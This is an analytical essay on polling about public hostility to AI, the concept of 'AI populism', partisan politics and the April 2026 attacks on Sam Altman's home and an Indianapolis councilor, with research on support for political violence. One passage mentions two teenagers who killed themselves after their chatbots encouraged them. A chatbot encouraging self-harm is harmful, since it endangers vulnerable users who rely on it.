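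Quinnipiac's survey is the one in which hostility to AI and use of it both clearly rose. Over 11 months, the share of adults answering "more harm" rose 11 points, while the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent and the share who had used it to analyze data rose from 17 to 27 percent.

New technologies don't always win people over through use, though the internet may have. Krugman cites a Pew survey from 1999, when going online was still a novelty, in which Americans had very positive views of computers and technology, and internet users had the most positive views. He concludes that the hostility to AI is not the usual skepticism about change.

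### Why people use what they worry about

The simplest explanation is that the people who use AI and the people who worry about it are different. Half of adults don't use chatbots, and non-users are more pessimistic about AI. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, the figure was 62 percent.

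Quinnipiac's March figures show that this can't be the whole explanation. Twenty-seven percent of adults said they had never used AI tools, and 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good. Even if every non-user were a pessimist, non-users would account for only 27 of the 55 points. The other 28 points, or about half of the pessimists, must be people who have used AI, apart from a few who may not have answered the question about use. Users' real share of the pessimists is probably higher, since some non-users surely expect good things from AI or have no opinion.

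A change in who uses AI can also make users as a group look more hostile, even if nobody changes their mind. Enthusiasts try a new product first, and the average opinion among users falls as doubters join them. This may well have happened among American adults as a whole. It is a weaker explanation for Gen Z, whose use was steady while even daily users became less excited and hopeful.

People may also like the tool and fear its effects. Gottfried and colleagues asked users what chatbots did for them, and the answers were largely favorable. Forty-nine percent of adults use chatbots. Thirty percent of all adults, or about six in ten users, said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 percent said they hurt it. Twenty-eight percent said chatbots kept them better informed, and 5 percent said the opposite. The gap was smaller for creativity, with 21 percent saying chatbots helped and 11 percent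 saying they hurt. Adults under 30 were as likely to say chatbots hurt their creativity as to say they helped it.

People in the same survey were much more pessimistic about the next 20 years. Far more expected AI to have a bad effect on society than a good one, and even for themselves, 31 percent expected a bad effect and 23 percent a good one. In March, Quinnipiac found a similar contrast between people's views of the job market and of their own jobs. Seventy percent of adults thought AI would reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of people with jobs were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

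People can use AI more and still become more hostile to it. A graduate who uses ChatGPT to write 50 job applications saves a great deal of time, but she may be worse off if every other applicant does the same and the employer needs fewer graduates anyway. If she refused to use AI, she would lose the time savings and still be harmed by other people's use of it.

Some young people feel they have to use AI. A report on Gen Z quoted by Axios included a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it went against her ethics. In the Gallup survey of Gen Z, 52 percent of school students agreed that they would need to know how to use AI in college or other classes after high school, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski read the steady level of use as "reticent acceptance that this technology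 is here to stay".

Krugman goes further and argues that companies are forcing AI on people. Employers push it on their staff, partly because financial markets reward firms that adopt it quickly, and Google has built it into its search engine without a way to opt out. Pew's figures partly support the point about search. More adults read the AI summaries above their search results (60 percent) than use chatbots at all, but the summaries appear without anyone asking for them, so reading them is weak evidence of demand.

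Chatbots are different because people generally have to open them. Thirty-eight percent of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, and their managers may well require it. But a quarter of all adults use them for fun and a fifth for medical advice, which few employers require. None of these surveys measured how many people use AI only because they feel they must. Pressure probably explains part of the use at work and in school, but the public's attitude as a whole has more to do with people finding AI useful now while worrying about its future.

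### How the United States compares

Americans were among the people most worried about AI in a 25-country survey by Pew Research Center (2025). About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34 percent across all the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. In 15 countries, the most common answer was an equal mixture of concern and excitement, and in no country was it mainly excitement.

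Young Americans also look unusual. Across those 25 countries, older adults were particularly likely to be mainly concerned about AI, but in the United States a year later, adults under 30 were about as concerned as people over 65.

Two large surveys from September 2026 seem to disagree about the rest of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup report, finds that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37.

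Pew published its own 37-country survey five days before Gallup's, under a gloomier headline, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). Lippert also reports that concern is most widespread in high-income countries and growing in some places. Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). As with American opinion, the two results are compatible because people can feel positive about AI in general and still expect it to destroy jobs.

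Concern about AI also jumped outside the United States after 2022. The polling company Ipsos asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. In figures reproduced by Stanford HAI, the share who agreed rose from 39 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, then was 50 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. The list of countries changed over time, but the pattern closely resembles the one Pew found in the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) links the jump to the arrival of ChatGPT and finds that attitudes have changed little since.

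Despite nervousness abroad, optimism about AI grew. The share of Ipsos respondents who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52 percent in 2022 to 59 percent in 2025. It grew even in some of the more skeptical countries, by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France.

Countries disagree more about AI's effect on jobs. In a 2025 survey, 67 percent of Americans and 68 percent of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, while more than 60 percent of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and India expected it to create more jobs than it eliminated. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed and well below the average of 54 percent.

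Employees in several poorer countries also report using AI more. In a 2025 University of Melbourne survey of 47 countries, more than 80 percent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI regularly at work, and a similar share trusted it. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly and 40 to 48 percent trusted it. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the real difference is probably smaller.

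Worry about AI has also grown in other countries where use is heavy. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose by 2.

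## What is AI populism, and do people's views fit it?

The New Republic took the phrase "AI populism" from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who writes about the people who build AI. In February 2026 she spent a week in Washington meeting their opponents. In her account of the trip, *my week with the AI populists* (2026), she asked how everyone can use AI daily and still tell pollsters they hate it. In an April 14 newsletter post, *AI populism's warning shots*, she answered that some people judge AI by who is behind it and what it will do to society, so a helpful chatbot doesn't win them over.

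Others had already connected AI with populism, including Talking Points Memo in its November 2025 piece *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*. But The New Republic's article used Sun's definition, and changed its meaning.

### What the definition includes

Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a normal technology. An AI populist can therefore agree that a chatbot is just software, but also believes that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto a public that doesn't want it. In this view, they do so for "sinister aims" such as "capitalist efficiency", which means layoffs, and "population management", which means surveillance.

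The last part of the definition is that AI populists care little whether ChatGPT helps them personally, or whether Waymo's driverless taxis are somewhat safer than human drivers. They think the social change these tools represent matters far more than the benefits.

Many political scientists define populism similarly. In 2004 Cas Mudde described it as an ideology that divides society into "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will. Mudde calls it a "thin" ideology because it implies little about most policies and usually attaches itself to a fuller set of ideas, such as socialism or nationalism. In Sun's account, billionaires are the elite and the unwilling public is the people. AI populism is also thin in Mudde's sense. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast about AI, that AI populists include union advocates,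 social conservatives, environmentalists and defenders of states' rights.

Other scholars define populism as a strategy in which a leader seeks power by appealing directly to many unorganized followers. AI populism fits that definition less well, because in the spring of 2026 it had no single leader. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose videos against AI spread widely, was one of several politicians in both parties who had taken up the subject.

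The New Republic presented Sun's words as a definition of the "populist backlash toward AI", but she was defining the narrower worldview of AI populism. People can join a backlash for any reason, including a retired couple who object to their electricity bill. The article in effect attributed a set of beliefs about billionaires to everyone who had a complaint about AI.

Its quotation of Sun's definition also stops at "unwilling public", just before the sinister aims. Those aims are the part of the definition closest to Mudde's word "corrupt", since populists think the elite is wicked as well as remote. If billionaires are merely out of touch, they could learn what people want and change course, but learning that won't help if they want layoffs and surveillance.

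The article left out usefulness too, and then argued that people might accept AI's downsides if they could see clear benefits. That may well be true of the public, but it isn't true of AI populists as Sun describes them.

### Why Sun expects resistance

Sun's friends in the AI industry tell her that moratoria on data centers are foolish because the construction will just move to another country. She thinks they are probably right about that but are missing the point. Most people don't know anyone who works at an AI company or on AI policy, and they have no real say in how the technology develops. So they use whatever leverage they can find, such as turning up at a planning meeting to shout.

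Established interest groups have a different motive. Nobody knows how fast AI is moving or where it will end up, which makes it a convenient reason for policies that people already wanted. Sun calls "because AI" the new "because China", after the way Washington used competition with China. Sanders has a new argument for public health insurance or a tax on billionaires, and the Pentagon has a reason to take more control over private companies. When Sun returned to Washington in late March, unions, environmentalists and social conservatives were rushing to write AI plans. If she is right about their motives, political campaigns against AI can multiply even when public opinion stays the same.

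In her 80,000 Hours interview, Sun distinguished these groups from AI safety researchers, who worry about what the technology itself might do. AI populists are less interested in how models work than in the concentration of wealth and power. The article's opening example, the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house, is hard to place in either group. He had written about human extinction, which is mainly a safety researcher's worry, but Sun notes that he also called AI executives sociopaths who were almost nothing like his readers.

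Sun quotes a passage from *The Technology Trap*, a history of automation, in which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that people's attitudes to technological progress depend on how it affects their incomes. Frey distinguishes enabling technologies from those that replace workers, which people are more likely to resist. The telescope let astronomers see the moons of Jupiter and put few people out of work. The power loom did the work of hand-loom weavers, who fought it because it threatened their living.

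Frey's argument explains resistance to AI better than it explains AI populism. If attitudes follow income, a worker who earns more because of AI should come to like it, but earning more would not change the mind of a populist in Sun's sense.

Much of the hostility also arrived before any large loss of income. An essay from May 2026, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, found hardly any evidence in the employment figures that Americans were losing their jobs to AI. Recent graduates did have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers in general, but that gap had opened in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out.

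Frey could still be right if people react to losses they expect, or to losses they see around them. The essay cites work by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. One accountant's layoff can worry many other accountants, which would help explain why far more workers expect AI to reduce jobs in general than fear for their own.

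### A bargain to share the gains

Sun thinks the conflict can end peacefully only through "some kind of grand bargain", a major policy plan that deals with the public's main fears about AI and redistributes a meaningful part of the gains. She admits in a footnote that she doesn't know what the plan would look like.

She was more specific in May on the Bankless podcast episode *AI Populism* (2026), though she warned that she was no policy expert. If AI companies come to dominate the economy, she would raise taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. The money could pay for longer unemployment insurance, perhaps one or two years instead of the six months California offers, and for health coverage not tied to an employer. She was also interested in a public wealth fund. If machines could eventually do most work, she would shorten the working week in stages, because she would rather see 90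 percent of people work two days a week than 10 percent work full time.

Her model is the 20th-century American factory. Companies brought in many machines without provoking mass violence, and she thinks one strong explanation is that the workers had unions. Managers had to negotiate with them and agree to terms such as raising wages with productivity. Most of the software engineers and marketers whose work AI now threatens have no union to negotiate for them.

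*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* uses the same period to argue nearly the opposite. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist politician Huey Long was threatening something more radical. The essay argues that people who need a social contract have to extract it from the powerful, so a bargain results from conflict and can't be arranged beforehand to prevent it. It adds that an offer from the AI companies would lack legitimacy, because the public they would be settling with hasn't yet decided what it wants. The essay suggests that the companies commit now to share profits and compensate workers if measured unemployment reaches a certain level. That seems a sensible compromise, because it would bind the companies if the job losses come but cost them little otherwise.

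Money may also be the wrong remedy for some of the losses. In a conversation reported by Harvard's Ash Center, the conservative policy analyst Oren Cass said that "the social safety net cannot replace a lack of decently paid jobs." Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that early retirement worked tolerably well for a 55-year-old steelworker but doesn't help a 22-year-old who can't get a first job. He therefore tentatively favors subsidizing companies that hire young people.

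The bargain also seems inconsistent with Sun's own definition. If AI populists don't care how useful AI is, why would they care about a share of its profits? When 80,000 Hours asked her a similar question, she replied that their mistrust comes from inequality and the cost of living, so a visible share of the wealth might reduce it even though medical breakthroughs alone would not. Half joking, she proposed mailing people a big gold check marked "Trump x OpenAI". But she had told Bankless that much of the anger about inequality is really about power, and that people dislike the idea of a basic income because it would make them dependent on whoever pays it. By that reasoning, a check from OpenAI might make some of them angrier.

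### Do people think the elite will gain at their expense?

*Artificial Debates*, an essay on the politics of AI, asserts that Americans think only the wealthy profit from AI, and calls this "a textbook setup for a populist backlash". Krugman likewise says that people widely and rightly see AI as a technology that will concentrate wealth at the top. Pew's polls test the idea only indirectly. In its 2024 surveys, 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. We would expect such a gap if people saw AI as a project for insiders. But respondents were answering only about themselves, and someone who expects no benefit may think nobody else will benefit much either.

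Another Pew result fits the populist story poorly. In February 2026, more adults expected AI to have a good effect on them personally than on society. People who saw AI as a scheme to enrich others at their expense would probably expect to do worse than society as a whole. This is only weak evidence, because people are often more hopeful about their own lives than about the country.

Many Americans may hold a milder view that comes from experience and doesn't require a belief in sinister aims. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that new technology has winners and losers, and that after the past 20 years many people "are not convinced they're going to be the winners".

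The closest result on surveillance is also from February. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3 percent expected it to make their information more secure. But people who expected less security could have been thinking of hackers and scam calls rather than "population management".

### Distrust of companies and of government

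Populists distrust politicians as well as billionaires, and many Americans distrust both on AI. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, up from 62 percent in 2024, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in the companies. Those shares add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of adults lacked confidence in both, and the real figure is probably much higher.

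But distrust of the government depends heavily on party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey in which 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The pattern was reversed for the European Union, which 54 percent of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted. People who rejected elites in general would be unlikely to trust the European Union.

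Gottfried and colleagues also report that Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a change from 2024. The presidency has since passed from a Democrat to a Republican, so some of what looks like populist distrust of the state is probably ordinary dislike of the other party's president.

### How many people could be AI populists?

Someone has to hold several beliefs at once to fit Sun's definition, and separate poll results can't show how many people do. The 59 percent who distrusted the companies could include all of the 40 percent who expected AI to be bad for society, or almost none of them. The two views surely go together to some extent, but the published totals don't show how closely.

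They do allow a rough upper limit on the share of adults who are AI populists. One strict definition is someone who has no confidence at all in AI companies and expects AI's effect on society to be very negative. In the February survey, 21 percent gave the first answer and 20 percent the second, so at most a fifth of adults could have given both, and probably fewer did. A looser definition would also include many people who simply think that the companies are careless and the government should watch them.

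Most of the common worries about AI can be explained without populism. Seven in ten adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, but an economist who admires Sam Altman could expect the same. A family near a data center may want a lower electricity bill without having any view on billionaires.

Worries about children can combine both kinds of objection. Sun found that everyone in Washington knew the names of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, two teenagers who killed themselves after their chatbots encouraged them. Social conservatives saw the deaths as a sign that machines were replacing human relationships, while progressives saw them as a sign that companies didn't care whom they harmed. A parent may hold neither view and only want an age limit.

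A practical way to tell whether someone's view is populist is to ask what would satisfy them. An age limit that worked would satisfy the parent, and a lower bill would satisfy the family. Neither would satisfy someone who rejects AI as an elite project. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* quotes the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, who thinks voters mostly want practical remedies: "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse." The September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it supports his view, as does the large number of people who use chatbots by choice.

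Sun herself doesn't claim that most people are AI populists. She told Bankless that the movement was growing fast but was not yet a primary force in American politics. She also said people do not have populist feelings about medical advice from chatbots, because most find it useful, and said a New York bill to restrict it was stupid.

### New worldview or old grievance?

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, disputes that AI populism is a new worldview. He argued this in *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism*, published on May 15, after students had booed a speaker for praising AI. In a passage quoted in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a newsletter essay, Merchant doubts that most people see AI as a "political project hatched by billionaires". He thinks they see it as an extension of an already unfair economy, and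 expect it to make the economy more unfair. He concludes that AI populism is just populism. In July he discussed his interviews with hundreds of workers on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, which presented the disruption they described as a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage over workers.

Sun and Merchant disagree less than this suggests. Sun also told 80,000 Hours that AI populists see AI as an extension of an older concern about corporate power. The two differ over whether AI has given people new beliefs or only a new target, and Merchant's account assumes less about what the public believes. A student can boo because she expects AI to make a bad job market worse, without having any theory about what Altman wants. The polls fit Merchant's account better, since they find much more worry about jobs than hatred of AI executives, most of whom the public barely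 knows.

At least one AI leader also traces the hostility to older grievances. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes this person on his blog as saying that the public's negative view of AI is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and that people always suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. This diagnosis is convenient for someone who runs an AI company because it puts most of the blame on other people, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

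*The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* argues that elites in English-speaking countries shared wealth fairly widely until about 1980 and have looked after themselves since, so people there don't believe promises to share the gains from AI. In China, where living standards have risen enormously over the same period, people are more hopeful.

The comparison with China is plausible, but people in Italy, Brazil and Greece were about as worried about AI as Americans were in Pew's 25-country survey. Sun, who spent two weeks in China asking people about AI, doubts that the Chinese are simply optimistic. She told 80,000 Hours that many seemed resigned to AI because they saw no way to resist it and feared falling behind.

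### Which party will take it up?

After 2023, concern about AI rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans until the two parties were about equally concerned in June 2025. Anderson and Bishop report that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. The share of Republicans fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50 percent. By June 2026, Democrats were more concerned than Republicans.

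Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, had predicted in August 2025 that populism would spread unevenly, with Democrats campaigning against AI and large technology companies over jobs and Republicans much more hesitant to do so. Many Democrats already distrusted big corporations. Republicans could hardly campaign against the AI boom because they held power during it, had allied themselves with technology executives and relied on some of them for money. The jobs most at risk also seemed to belong to young office workers in cities, who tend to vote Democratic. Republicans could even present losing some office work in exchange for construction jobs as a good trade for the country.

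Public opinion has since moved roughly as Leicht expected, though some Republican politicians have not. Senator Josh Hawley has pushed for strict rules on chatbots, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, held a roundtable with a leading advocate of pausing AI. By the summer of 2026, Leicht was telling ChinaTalk that AI had become a symbol for the populist wings of both parties. He also thought the stories about AI might never merge and could instead "die three separate deaths".

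*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argued in May that the populist backlash had not started. The essay defines a backlash as concrete demands for punitive policies as well as bad feeling, which is a stricter standard than The New Republic's. It found that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed when pollsters asked about regulation in general, but differed clearly on more specific questions, with Democrats more in favor of intervening in the economy. State bills followed the same pattern. Democrats mostly wrote bills to limit the monitoring of workers and the use of AI to hire and fire them, while Republicans preferred to collect data on job losses and plan training.

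The essay predicts that the real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points, an admittedly arbitrary number, and the public blames AI. Leicht thinks much less would be enough, because so many politicians would have a reason to exploit any layoffs. He imagines a company that fails, blames AI and puts 20,000 people out of work. The company's claim wouldn't have to be true, he says, since companies already blame AI for layoffs that have little to do with it.

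## What happened in the April 2026 attacks, and does such violence work?

The New Republic opened its article with two attacks and treated them as the violent extreme of the revolt it saw in the polls. But the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's house had written about human extinction, and nobody has publicly identified the person who shot at Ron Gibson's. The article also claimed that people online seemed to enjoy the attacks and that violence fails as a political tactic. The research on both claims is more complicated than the article suggested.

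### Thirteen shots in Indianapolis

The Indianapolis shooting came first. Shortly before 1 a.m. on Monday, April 6, someone fired 13 rounds at Gibson's home, according to local television station WRTV's *‘No Data Centers’*. Gibson and his 8-year-old son were inside, but neither was hurt. In CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*, Gibson says the gunfire woke them and he ran to reassure the boy.

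The New Republic put the shooting three days before the firebomb, which would make it April 7, but it happened four days before, on Monday, April 6. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), published on Tuesday, April 7, places the attack on Monday morning.

Gibson called the shooting a "targeted attack" and said he still supported the data center. People around Indianapolis had opposed such projects for some time, but Axios reported that this was the first time the opposition had turned violent. Police had made no arrests by May 4, according to WFYI's *Indianapolis council approves data center for Martindale-Brightwood* (2026), and appear to have made none since.

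### The firebomb in San Francisco

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, they allege, he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, starting a fire on top of the driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Police arrested him there.

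The officers found a document titled "Your Last Warning", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). It argued against AI, called for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama used it to admit trying to kill Altman and to ask others to join him. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived "by some miracle", he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama had also emailed a version to his former college that day.

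On April 12, two days after the firebomb, shots were reported near Altman's house. Their location alone does not establish a motive, and The New Republic did not count the incident among the attacks.

### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama faces two prosecutions over the same morning's events. The federal government charged him on April 13 with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that includes firebombs under federal law. The first charge carries 5 to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10.

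The state charges are more serious. California prosecutors filed eight, including two counts of attempted murder, and the penalties range from 19 years to life in prison. To convict him of attempted murder, they must prove that he intended to kill.

Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that federal prosecutors were treating the attack as domestic terrorism. But in their own announcement, the prosecutors said they would do so if the evidence showed that the defendant had acted to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but has no general charge of that name, so the label would matter mainly for his sentence.

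His lawyers have disputed the state's account since his first court appearance on April 14. Diamond Ward, a San Francisco public defender, called the case "a property crime at best" and said that her client had autism and a history of mental illness and was in an acute crisis at the time. His parents said in a statement that they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that police had never arrested him before. Ward accused prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man to please a billionaire. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed intent to murder and that she would have brought the same case if the victim had been any other resident.

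Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and the judge granted Ward's request for a mental health evaluation. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026), Ward said Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI.

A week later, Ward asked the court to release him or set bail at \$10,000. She said he had worked at a pizzeria and attended community college until his health declined, and that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that he had planned the trip for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" that nobody died. She also complained that the defense had blacked out most of the doctor's report it handed over. Judge Kenneth Wine kept him in jail. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that Wine accepted that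 the defendant might be seriously ill, but said that at a bail hearing he had to protect the public.

The next details came out on July 8. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion. Diversion lets a California judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment, and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. Ward said the defense was not seeking diversion for the time being. She also said Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment.

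The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. As of the July hearing, no court had decided whether the defendant was guilty or how ill he had been.

### Did the attacks have the same motive?

According to court filings, Moreno-Gama opposed AI in his writings because he believed it endangered humanity, and he warned of "impending extinction". The New Republic adds that he called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Nothing prosecutors have made public suggests he was angry about layoffs or electricity bills.

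The difference matters because the article offers remedies for a populist revolt. Someone who believes that AI will soon kill everyone would gain nothing from a local vote against a data center if the company could build in the next county, and a public wealth fund would not help if everyone died.

The defense's account makes it even harder to read the attack as a sign of the public mood. Illness and ideology can both help explain an attack, since a person in a psychotic state can fix on a fear that many healthy people share. The fear may then determine whom he attacks, while the illness helps explain why he attacks anyone. Most adults in Quinnipiac's September poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost no one with that concern has committed such an attack, so the belief alone can't be enough to cause one.

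The motive in Indianapolis is harder to establish because the note opposed data centers without giving a reason. Residents of Martindale-Brightwood, the historically Black neighborhood where Metrobloks wanted to build a data center, had mostly talked about lead in the soil, noise, water and power. WFYI traces their distrust to railroads and lead smelters that closed and left contamination behind. The shooter may have shared those worries, hated AI, or had some other reason for wanting Gibson to back down. It is not known whether the shooter lived in the neighborhood.

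The article had a suspect for only one of the two attacks, and that suspect's grievance didn't fit its account. The grievance in the other attack did fit, but there was no suspect to connect it to. Both attacks are evidence that disputes about AI can turn violent, but they are poor evidence that a single movement is producing the violence.

### Where AI safety groups stand on violence

The firebombing was particularly awkward for groups that campaign against the danger Moreno-Gama wrote about. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to the training of more powerful AI models, organizes legal protests and rejects violence. Stop AI, a smaller group, blocks the entrances of AI companies but is also committed to nonviolence.

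In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its members had assaulted a colleague and renounced nonviolence. It said it had warned the police and AI companies because it feared he might get a weapon. OpenAI temporarily locked down its San Francisco offices.

These groups have a practical reason to oppose attacks as well as a moral one. If the danger comes from any sufficiently powerful model, stopping one company leaves its rivals free to build the same thing. The usual proposal is therefore a treaty that governments would enforce. To get one, campaigners need officials to meet them and ordinary people to join them, and an attack on an executive makes both less likely.

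A fair test of a group that warns of catastrophe is whether it tells followers that violence would help, and PauseAI tells them it would not. Critics can reply that telling people they are about to die invites desperate acts, whatever rules a group adopts. That may be true, but it would apply to anyone who sincerely warns of a catastrophe, including climate scientists and opponents of nuclear weapons.

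### Did the public revel in the attacks?

The New Republic wrote that people seemed to revel in the attacks, and its evidence was Instagram comments. The writer limited the claim to social media, but then wrote that Stanford's AI Index "further reinforced" the commenters' mood. However, a person can be gloomy about AI's effect on jobs and still be horrified by a firebomb.

Instagram comments are a bad sample of even Instagram users' opinions. Most people who see a post never comment, and those who do tend to have strong feelings or a joke to make. Likes then push the most striking remarks to the top. On Hacker News, readers of The New Republic's article disagreed about whether peaceful activism works, and a journalist could have quoted either side as representative of online opinion.

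A closer comparison is the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, which many people celebrated online. Most of the public did not share that mood. In an Emerson College poll of voters that month, 68 percent called the killer's actions unacceptable and 17 percent called them acceptable. Among voters under 30, however, a disturbing 41 percent called them acceptable.

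That 41 percent may be unreliable. If about 150 of the poll's 1,000 respondents were under 30, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. Online surveys also attract some people who click through without reading, and many of them claim to be young. In a Pew Research Center online survey that anyone could join, 12 percent of those who gave their age as under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine.

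Careless answers inflate a poll's result most when true support is low. Suppose that 2 percent of attentive respondents support an act of violence, and that a fifth of the sample picks "yes" or "no" at random. Half of the careless group will then say yes, and measured support will be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6 percent. Careless respondents account for 10 of those 11.6 points. If true support were 50 percent, the same random clicking would not change the result.

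Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and Clayton Nall tested how much unclear questions and inattentive respondents inflate survey results in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022). They ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people. Respondents read about a specific violent act, said whether it was justified, and answered a factual question to check that they had paid attention. Earlier surveys had put support for partisan violence between 8 and 40 percent, with a median of 18.5 percent. With clearer questions and attentive respondents, the median fell to 2.9 percent. Nearly everyone, including many who had called the violence justified, wanted the attacker charged with a crime.

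Vague questions also inflate estimates of support for violence, because "violence" can mean anything from a shove to an assassination. Two polls from September 2025, the month a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, worded the question differently and got very different results. In a Marist poll, 30 percent agreed that Americans may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track. In a YouGov poll, 11 percent said violence could sometimes be justified to achieve political goals. Someone could agree with Marist's statement because they expect violence, even if they don't approve of it, or because they are thinking of a revolution against a dictator.

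The study by Westwood and colleagues also has limits. They asked about violence between Democrats and Republicans, and people may be more forgiving when the victim is a rich executive whom they blame for their troubles, as the poll about Thompson's killing suggests. Opinion may also have hardened since 2022. But even if only 2.9 percent of American adults approved of such an attack, that would be nearly 8 million people, far more than enough to fill the comments under a few Instagram posts. So we should expect the ugly reaction that The New Republic saw even if almost everyone was appalled.

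### "Never an answer", and never effective?

The New Republic dismissed violence in one sentence, writing that it is never an answer, "nor is it a politically effective tactic". The first claim is moral and the second is empirical, so they need separate arguments. Throwing a firebomb at a family's home would be wrong even if it changed the law. Someone who opposes such attacks only because they fail would have to reconsider whenever a study found that one had worked.

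Some studies do find that, but the best-known research supports the article. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim, normally within a year of its peak, and clearly contributed to that result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent.

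Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by how many people take part. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people will join a strike or a march than an armed group. Soldiers and officials are more likely to have friends or relatives in a large crowd, and may then refuse orders.

Movements choose their own methods, so the comparison isn't an experiment. People may take up arms where the government shoots protesters and peaceful methods look hopeless, in which case violent campaigns would fail more often simply because their task was harder. Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted for features such as the type of regime and still found an advantage for nonviolence, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between campaigns. Many of the campaigns they counted as nonviolent also included some rioting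 on the fringes. Both methods have since become less successful, but nonviolence has kept its advantage. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth put the success rate since 2010 at below 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns and about 8 percent for violent ones.

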